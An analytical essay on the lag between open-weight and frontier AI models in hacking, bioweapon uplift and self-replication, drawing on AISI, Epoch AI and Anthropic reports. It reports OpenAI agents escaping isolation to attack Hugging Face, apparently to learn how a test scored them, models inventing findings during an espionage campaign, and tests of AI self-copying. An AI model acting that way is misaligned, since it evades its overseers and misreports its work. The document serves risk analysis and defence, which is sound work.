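The online tracker of yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple definition of the lag. If an open-weight model comes out on date D, and a closed model first scored at least as well on date T, then

lag = D − T

Epoch AI measures lags on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points, in October 2025 and at four months, or 8 points, in May 2026. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

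The lag of any single model is less certain. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so by these scores Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released three days later.

The lag also depends on the test. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on the index that yaroslavvb used. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests and found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. People who want to run a model at home may wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched the frontier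 within a year.

### Hacking tasks

AISI's finding that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking comes from two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for people with a technical background but little cybersecurity experience, and only 8 as requiring more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind.

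The other kind of test simulated an attack on a whole network. The largest part of the published results comes from "The Last Ones", a made-up company with about 20 computers, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was new.

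Both lags were shorter than the six to ten months AISI found in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The open models were also cheaper. One run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

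AISI gives the network attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't establish that a model could break into a well-defended company. On the other hand, AISI didn't tune the open models for the tests, so they may be slightly more capable than their results show.

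### A short lag and a wide gap

Open-weight models look much further behind in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of Moonshot's next model in July. The two institutes used the same network attack and ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. A model gets partial credit for each step towards a working *exploit*, a program that uses a flaw to attack. The last step is to run any code the attacker likes on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives some of the figures for the other models:

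| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Complete exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 or 7 for the best two |

A gap this wide is compatible with a lag of a few months if the leaders have improved quickly in the meantime. In June, GLM-5.2 matched models from February on AISI's short tasks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. Those jumps widened the gap in capability but did not affect GLM-5.2's four-month lag.

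Hard tests with many steps also make small differences in reliability look large. If the 32 steps of the network attack were equally hard and independent, a model that completes one attempt in ten would fail at 6.9% of the steps, and one that completes seven in ten would fail at 1.1%. The better model would make about one-sixth as many errors per step. This is only an illustration, because ten attempts are too few for a reliable estimate, but a large compute advantage might produce a sixfold difference.

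The results for Kimi K3 are preliminary, and its hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run. The institutes also tested the US models with their safeguards switched off, and the public versions would have refused some of these tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern in separate tests. Kimi K3 completed long attacks in a set where GLM-5.2 had solved nothing, but neither model had a verified success in a harder set, FrontierCyber.

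### The next open-weight model

AISI warned that its July result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat April's jumps. Z.ai partly answered that question in August with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained the model specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

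Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, where it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That difference could easily be chance. On this task, an open-weight model had caught up in four to five months with a model that most people had never been allowed to use. But Mythos Preview was no longer the best model by then. The leading US models had built complete exploits for nearly half the flaws in the July test, though the two test set-ups may not be comparable.

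On an average of many hacking tests, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in October 2026, even though the model was ahead on CyberGym and about even with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. A developer with less compute can apparently catch up sooner in a field by concentrating on it. An attacker doesn't need a model that is good at everything, so the average lag may overstate how long defenders have.

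### What the lags leave out

Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek have research teams and plenty of hardware, so their lags are a poor guide to how long a small actor would need to train such a model itself.

Epoch AI's estimates do show that much less compute can be enough to match an earlier model. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 86 times less than Grok 4. That much compute would cost $6 million at the price per FLOP of the Grok 4 run. Kimi K2.5 came out six and a half months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on the Capabilities Index. If compute efficiency improved 4-fold a year, the formula L = ln r / ln g would predict a lag of 3.2 years for a developer with 86 times less compute.

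Grok 4 probably used its compute poorly, which would explain part of the difference. GPT-5 scored higher a month later with perhaps an eighth of the compute, though Epoch AI labels the compute figures for both models speculative. But an actor with an eleventh of GPT-5's compute should be about 1.7 years behind, yet Kimi K2.5 was less than 2 points below GPT-5 less than six months later.

Copying may explain some of the rest. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 was strong on general tests but weak at hacking, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and Moonshot would have had few outputs on advanced hacking to copy. The accusation is unproven, and Moonshot may just have given hacking less attention. If the accusation is true, the lag would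 be longer for a group that had to do all the work itself.

Most lags run from one public release to another, but a leading developer has its model for some time before releasing it, so its real head start is longer if it does something useful with the model in the meantime.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic tried to do this in April 2026. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and started Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find flaws in their own and other people's software. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) names Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft among the 12 companies that joined at the start. By 22 May there were about 50 partners. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

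Anthropic also searched open-source software itself, and it publishes a running count. Its models produce candidates, and six outside security firms try to reproduce them. Anthropic or the firms then report flaws to the program's *maintainers*, the people who look after its code and who are often volunteers. VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

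| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates the outside firms had reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Candidates they had confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |

In November, 31,590 candidates were still waiting for review, and patching was even slower than review. Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number patched by about 3. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more. This estimate is rough because some reports are wrong and Anthropic's count misses some fixes.

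Maintainers already had little spare time. A post on longform.social quotes Anthropic as saying that maintainers were dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic also pointed out in May that its 90-day period for private repairs hadn't ended for many flaws. That was a fair explanation for the low count then, but it is weaker in November.

Because reviewers were scarce, Anthropic began sending reports without outside review to maintainers who wanted them. These made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports in November. The total had been higher in October, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the reported flaws turned out to be duplicates. Sending reports sooner therefore moved some of the checking from paid firms to the maintainers.

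### Disputes over the results

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has checked the public ledger behind these counts several times. In June, VulnCheck found 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had claimed 88 security advisories. In November, he found 217 fixed flaws, fewer than the 629 on the dashboard, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Anthropic keeps a flaw's details secret until its disclosure period ends, which could explain part of the difference. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports Garrity's conclusion that the project was overwhelming maintainers with underwhelming findings.

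He also questioned the figure of 94.2%, which is the share of reviewed candidates that the outside firms confirmed. Anthropic includes duplicates in this figure, and also real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach them. The figure therefore measures whether the models find real flaws, but not how many useful repairs will follow.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, had a less encouraging experience. By early November, he had examined 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic. He decided that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. One project may not be typical, but even false reports take time to rule out.

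In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Secrecy protects users until a fix is ready, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how much the program has protected them. The count of patches is the most reliable figure because anyone can check a released fix.

### One browser and 680 projects

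Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used its head start much more quickly. Its work with Claude Opus 4.6, which began in February, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. It then got Mythos Preview, and Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced 271 fixes from that model in Firefox 150. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

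By comparison, the 680 open-source projects on Anthropic's list patched 532 flaws between late May and early November. Mozilla's bugs came from several sources, so the numbers don't measure exactly the same thing. Still, Mozilla's full-time engineers fixed almost as many in a month as those projects did in more than five. Mozilla could set other work aside, and nobody else had to approve its repairs.

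Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the improvement partly to better models and partly to better techniques for directing them and filtering out useless results. A volunteer with the same model but no time to develop such techniques would probably do worse.

Mozilla believes that defenders can now win decisively. Attackers benefit from flaws that people can find but machines can't, because they can spend months of expert work on a single one. If machines can find all of these flaws cheaply, defenders can look for them all too. Mozilla said it had found no kind of flaw that people could discover but Mythos Preview couldn't. This is the strongest practical evidence for Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which more searching eventually helps the defender, but it doesn't establish that Firefox is nearly out of flaws.

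### From a fix to an installed update

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested what a trailing model, GLM-5.3, could do against Firefox after all this work. Firefox's developers publish repairs in its public code before sending them to users, so an attacker can read a repair and work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six releases between 17 September and 26 October, and built exploits, at about $1,000 each, that could read a file on a user's computer when the user opened a web page. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the test, adds that each took 12 to 48 hours.

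The model also rediscovered an unpublished flaw that let it escape the protected area where Firefox runs web pages. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of work, so browsers differ a good deal in how hard they are to attack. But five months of defensive work with a better model hadn't made Firefox safe from an open-weight one.

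Closed models can do the same. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it turned 8 into working exploits. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, it built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes a Google finding that at least one criminal operation no longer needs a person to turn a new patch into an attack.

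Each repair therefore starts a race between attackers and the people installing it. If an exploit takes two days to write and a hospital tests updates for 30 days before installing them, the hospital is exposed for 28 days. A better system for finding flaws makes this worse at first because it produces more repairs to install. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from an average of about 100 a month in 2025, and attributed the number to AI.

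Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once its maintainers release a fix, and warns that many people may not have installed it. Its dashboard doesn't count installations, which is the biggest gap in the evidence.

Some software developers now release security fixes more often. Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly updates. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, have also sped up their releases because different researchers keep finding flaws that AI tools have already found. This overlap helps defenders who fix flaws quickly, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted, but harms those who wait. When attackers began using a serious OpenSSH flaw in November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

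Patching in a hurry can cause new problems. One of Microsoft's April updates could make certain Windows servers restart repeatedly. Canonical, which develops Ubuntu, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished testing them. Those customers must decide whether it is riskier to install such a patch or to wait.

Attackers never seem to use most flaws. Hackaday notes that by November 2026, organisations had catalogued roughly 95,000 flaws that year, while CISA had listed only about 200 as known targets of attacks. An overworked administrator could install the fixes for those 200 first. But the list includes only flaws that someone noticed being attacked. A suspected Chinese espionage group used a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix came out.

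### Time available and time used

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and planned to release its weights two weeks later, between four and five months after Project Glasswing began. If maintainers patched open-source flaws at a steady rate, they had fixed about 400 by then, out of several thousand reports. A lead of six to seven months, the average lag Epoch AI estimated, would have given them about two more months, enough for perhaps 200 more patches. On these numbers, the lead was long enough for Mozilla to repair most of the flaws it had found, but much too short for the open-source projects as a group.

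Z.ai's own restricted release was far shorter. For two weeks, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. That might be enough time to warn a few large companies. At the rate on Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers would patch about 45 flaws in that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen longer restrictions, and that both require organisations to register before using the models best at hacking.

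OpenAI limited access to the hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. By then GLM-5.3 was available to anyone, so the restriction could only protect against abilities that Astra had and GLM-5.3 lacked. The blogger jyn thinks Glasswing and OpenAI's program for defenders, Daybreak, did a lot of good by finding and fixing flaws before open models caught up, though the companies later sold both as products. The public figures for Glasswing support this only in part, since most of the reported open-source flaws were still unpatched.

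### Who was left out

Most organisations couldn't use Mythos Preview during the months when it gave defenders the largest advantage. Anthropic later extended access to 150 more organisations, but small companies, local governments and most open-source projects still depended on others to find their flaws. The model also cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which may be a lot for a volunteer searching a large program repeatedly.

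Access to a lead can also depend on nationality. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government limited Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to US citizens in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, so foreign defenders and attackers could both download a weaker model. Restrictions like this may delay attackers, but they also mean fewer defenders can use the lead.

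More access wouldn't have helped the many maintainers who already had more reports than they could handle. In October, Anthropic offered maintainers a tool that scans their projects on request. This gives them more control over the flow of reports, though they still have to sort through the findings themselves.

### An attack by the leader's own systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test scored them. It resulted from a frontier developer's own experiment, not from models stolen by criminals or copied by a trailing developer.

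Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This supports Buterin's argument that people shouldn't depend on the leading developer for protection, since the danger came from a leading developer and some of the help came from a trailing model. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks defenses that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

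The attack also makes the months before a release, when only the leader has the model, look less safe. A developer could use its model during that time to repair other people's software, but it also runs its most dangerous tests then, on the system it understands least.

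## Whether systems a generation behind stay dangerous

An AI model doesn't get worse when a better one comes out. A criminal with last year's model can do everything with it that he could do last year, unless someone has since made his targets harder to attack. A frontier developer's newer systems therefore protect people from older ones only if somebody uses the newer systems, or the time before others catch up, to strengthen defenses.

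### Fixed and relative levels of capability

Some harms require a fixed level of capability. Growing a known pathogen takes the same skill whether or not someone else has a better AI, so a system that can teach this skill stays dangerous even as frontier systems improve. Other harms require the attacker to be better than the current defenders. A trading program can take money only from rivals that predict prices less accurately, and an intruder in a closely monitored network has to keep evading the defenders. A system that could do these things last year may fail this year because the defenders have upgraded theirs.

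Many harms fall in between, because defenders can raise the level an attack requires. Any model good enough to use a certain browser flaw can do so until the user installs the repair. After that, the attacker needs a different flaw. But this hardening happens one target at a time. Suppose a trailing system can break into every organisation that hasn't hardened its computers, and into no others. If a share u of organisations haven't done so, an attacker who tries n of them at random gets into at least one with probability

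1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

| Share of organisations not hardened | 30 tries | 300 tries | 3,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

A well-run bank may be safe from an old model that can still break into small hospitals. An extortionist can choose any victim that is still vulnerable, while a spy who wants one company's files has to get past that company's defenses.

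### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to break into computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

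Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, but the group needed only a 2025 model to do this damage. The group also relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source security tools. This suggests that the victims had fairly ordinary weaknesses, which an older model can still exploit wherever they haven't been fixed.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so people in the group had to check its results. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

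Anthropic ended the campaign by banning the group's accounts and warning the affected organisations. A developer can do this only while its model runs on its own servers. In AISI's simulated network attack, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months after Anthropic detected the campaign. A group running GLM-5.2 on its own machines would have no account for a developer to monitor or ban.

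The case is weaker evidence about small actors, because this group was professional and well funded. Later reports suggest that others are catching up. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. WDBO reports that Anthropic believes even lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier.

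Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how well they organise AI agents to carry out a long job, and no longer in technical skill. If so, better orchestration could make an old model more dangerous after its release. But the study covers only people who used Claude and got caught, and most of them presumably used models that were current at the time.

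### Finding the same flaws with weaker models

The head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders is worth less if weaker models can already find the same flaws as Claude Mythos Preview. Several groups tested whether they can, using flaws that Anthropic had credited to Mythos Preview and maintainers had since fixed. Most of the tests include a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which is known for its security. Anthropic considered the FreeBSD flaw relatively straightforward and the OpenBSD flaw quite subtle.

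The tests differ mainly in how much help the models got. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight small or cheap models only the piece of code that contained each flaw, along with hints. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder test, in which five models had to search the whole file. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, two models divided the file into parts, then examined each part separately. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the right file for each of six flaws and let them try three times.

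| Test | What the models saw | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | the relevant code, with hints | all 8 models found it | 1 of 8 fully explained it |
| Vidoc Security | the file, in parts | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 found it every time | Opus 4.6 found it every time, GPT-5.4 never |
| Semgrep | the whole file | no complete answer in 40 attempts | no complete answer in 40 attempts |
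| David and Gervais | the whole file | GPT-5.5 found it 3 times in 3, an older Claude once, Kimi K2 never | no model found it |

Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts when Semgrep gave it the whole file, but found it in all three attempts when Vidoc had it work through the file in parts. The model was the same, so the difference probably came from how the testers organised the work, and a small actor can copy a better method cheaply.

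Three of the four tests come from companies that sell security tools. Fort founded AISLE, whose product uses AI to find and fix flaws, and the other two companies are Vidoc and Semgrep. Bruce Schneier, who called Mythos Preview marketing hype and cited Fort's results, advises AISLE, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a security tester's review of the evidence.

Across all six flaws, the models tested by David and Gervais of University College London succeeded in 6 of 54 attempts. The researchers call their Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Their version of Kimi K2 dates from July 2025. These two older models succeeded in 1 of 36 attempts, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18. With this simple set-up, models from a year earlier were much worse at finding flaws, even when looking in the right file.

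An attacker looking for new flaws doesn't know which file to open. In *System Over Model*, Fort tried to make up for this by having a simple program run GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time, on all of the roughly 35,000 files in FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system. Of the hundreds of possible bugs this produced, Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 that the program ranked highest and found several real ones, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. The whole project, including a similar search of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

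GPT-5.5 cost David and Gervais about $3.40 per attempt, so one attempt at each of 35,000 files would cost nearly $120,000. A small actor can search every file with a weak model or a few files with a strong one, whereas a frontier developer can easily afford to search every file with a strong one. This should give the frontier developer an advantage in finding subtle flaws. Fort's cheap scanner found the known FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, but Fort doesn't claim that it found the OpenBSD one.

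Other results favor the weaker models more. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a research tool that used the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a flaw that Mythos Preview had already found in wolfSSL, an encryption library. The run took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports that Mythos came 15th out of 17 at finding one kind of access-control flaw, and that an older Claude model found 69% more of these flaws than Mythos did. However, Semgrep scored Mythos differently from the others.

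Weak models also raise many false alarms. When Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code, five still reported a flaw in at least one of three runs. In the later scanner, which checked each finding several times, only one of six models made this error, and only once.

Together, the tests suggest that weaker models recognise a flaw in code they are shown much more easily than they find one unaided. A published repair helps an attacker roughly as much as Fort helped the small models, because it points to the right code. An older model is therefore especially dangerous to people who haven't installed a published repair.

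### Patched and monitored targets

An attacker who finds a flaw must still build a working exploit, and weaker models have had more trouble with that step. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Mythos Preview took full control of the target for 16 to 18 of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 did so for only one or two. This difficulty gave only temporary protection, since GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on the same test four to five months later.

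Hardening may hold up better when it makes the target itself more difficult to attack. In Epoch AI's tests of GLM-5.3, the failed attack on Chrome cost about 100 times as much as each working exploit for Firefox. The comparison doesn't show which of Chrome's defenses accounted for the difference.

By May 2026, the program cURL had been through many audits, which is apparently why the frontier model Mythos Preview found only one real vulnerability in it on its first pass, of low severity. After cURL's developers fixed that one, AISLE's tool found six more that Mythos Preview had missed, according to Fort.

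There is much less evidence about monitoring, because AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an earlier nine-stage simulation and gives results for the first three stages. Models released up to October 2025 completed the easiest of these three more and more often, but seldom completed the other two. By July 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had completed all 32 steps of a different simulated attack. The two simulations differ, but a network that is safe only because current models can't finish a long attack may not stay safe for long.

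### Known and new biological weapons

Help with a known pathogen is the clearest case of a harm that requires a fixed level of capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Open-weight models have since caught up with the models of 2025 on general tests. If those 2025 models were dangerous, open-weight models probably now are too, and nobody can withdraw them.

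Hong and colleagues tested this kind of help in a randomized trial published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks, either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). The researchers also estimated that AI made success on a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range was wide and included no benefit.

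The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 turned most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. Because so few people finished, a standard approximation puts the AI group's completion rate anywhere from about a fifth to nearly three times the other group's. Even a doubling would be serious if thousands of people tried. The trial also doesn't show what trained biologists could do with AI, or how much a 2026 model would help.

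AISI found larger effects on written tasks. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment, compared with people who used only the internet. The best models also scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. These results are consistent with the trial if novices struggle mainly with hands-on work. However, AISI also reports that novices succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with AI help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This could be because the model helped or because more determined people used it more.

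Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known kinds of weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help a more capable group, such as a team that includes experts, create new weapons that might do far more damage than past catastrophes.

A trailing model that reaches CB-1, meaning it can help people make known weapons, stays dangerous until someone makes those weapons harder to produce or less deadly. Because defenders know what these weapons are, they can screen DNA orders for them and stockpile treatments. A trailing model that reaches CB-2 could help people make new weapons, and defenders can't stockpile treatments for a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Defenses that work against many pathogens, such as air filters, would still help.

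Trailing systems with a narrow purpose may need very little compute to train. Training AlphaFold would cost only about $100 at the price per FLOP of Grok 4's training run. A small actor could afford the compute for a similar model, but might not be able to collect the data or know what to do with the results. Even a million times more compute gives a leading developer little control over who can build such tools.

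Developers have become better at making their own models refuse dangerous requests. AISI needed ten minutes of expert work to get past one model's biology safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. But anyone who has an open-weight model can cheaply remove its trained refusals. Some early research suggests developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, though a general learner might pick up the missing knowledge later.

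### Systems that copy themselves

An AI that can copy itself to other computers could keep running after its developer switched off the original. AISI has 20 tests of the separate skills this would require: obtaining a model's weights and computing power, starting a copy and keeping it running. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

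These tests are simplified, and each covers only part of what a model would have to do to copy itself. The models did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to start copies and keep them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, and it had found no model trying to copy itself without being told to.

Trailing models are improving too. In one controlled experiment in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an open-weight Qwen model copied an AI system to another computer in 19% of runs, compared with 0% for GPT-5, 6% for Claude Opus 4 and 81% for Claude Opus 4.6.

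A system's success rates on separate skills overstate its chance of copying itself, which requires all of them. If copying took four independent stages and the system had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. But it could try more than once. The number of copies grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one lasting copy before someone removes it. At 13% per attempt, each copy would need about eight attempts.

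An AI needs a fixed level of skill to copy itself to an unguarded computer, but how long the copy lasts depends on how quickly defenders find and remove it. A leading developer could therefore contain an older system even after failing to stop the first copy. Today's largest models would be easier to contain because they need expensive servers, which leaves them fewer places to hide and makes those places easier to check. A brain-like AGI that ran on one gaming GPU, as Byrnes imagines, could hide in millions of homes.

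### A trailing system that learns as well as a person

All these tests concern models that learn little after training. If the trailing system were itself a human-level general learner, some of its limits would disappear:

| What holds back today's trailing systems | Would it hold back a human-level learner? |
|---|---|
| Their users lack laboratory skills | less, because it could learn from failed experiments and teach its users |
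| They make up results | less, because it could learn to check its own work |
| They need people to organise long jobs | probably not |
| Experiments need materials, equipment and time | yes |
| Users have installed repairs | yes for known flaws, but it could look for others |
| Defenders watch the target | yes, if they keep improving their methods |

The best reason to expect such a system to stay dangerous is that it would keep learning after its makers finished training it. Defenders can test a language model and harden their systems against what it can do, but a general learner could study the new defenses and practise until it got past them. After two years of work, its design and hardware would still be a generation behind, but it might know more than the frontier system did when that system was new.

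It would also make expertise cheap. If each copy runs on one GPU, a group that could never recruit a virologist or a skilled hacker could run a hundred copies as virologists and a hundred as hackers for less than $300,000 a month, at the price per chip-hour given earlier.

On the other hand, the world already contains billions of human-level learners. Locks, audits, passwords and police all exist because people can learn to get around simpler protections. A new learner with ordinary human ability would face these defenses and any that the leader's better systems had added. It would also need to practise, but laboratory experiments take weeks and require supplies that a seller can refuse, and each failed attempt on a real network may alert its owner. Meanwhile, the leader could run a million learners that share what they learn, so the small actor's system might improve every month and still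 fall further behind.

This is a good reason to doubt that a trailing learner could take over the world. It is less reassuring about fixed-level harms, because the victims are no safer when the learner falls further behind. People with the skill to cause a catastrophe are rare, and most of them don't want to, so today's defenses have never had to stop thousands of hostile experts at once. In biology, attackers would still be slowed by needing a laboratory, and sellers of DNA and equipment could still refuse to supply them. An attack on software needs no laboratory, so the older system would be limited mainly by how many computers people had patched and how closely they monitored them.
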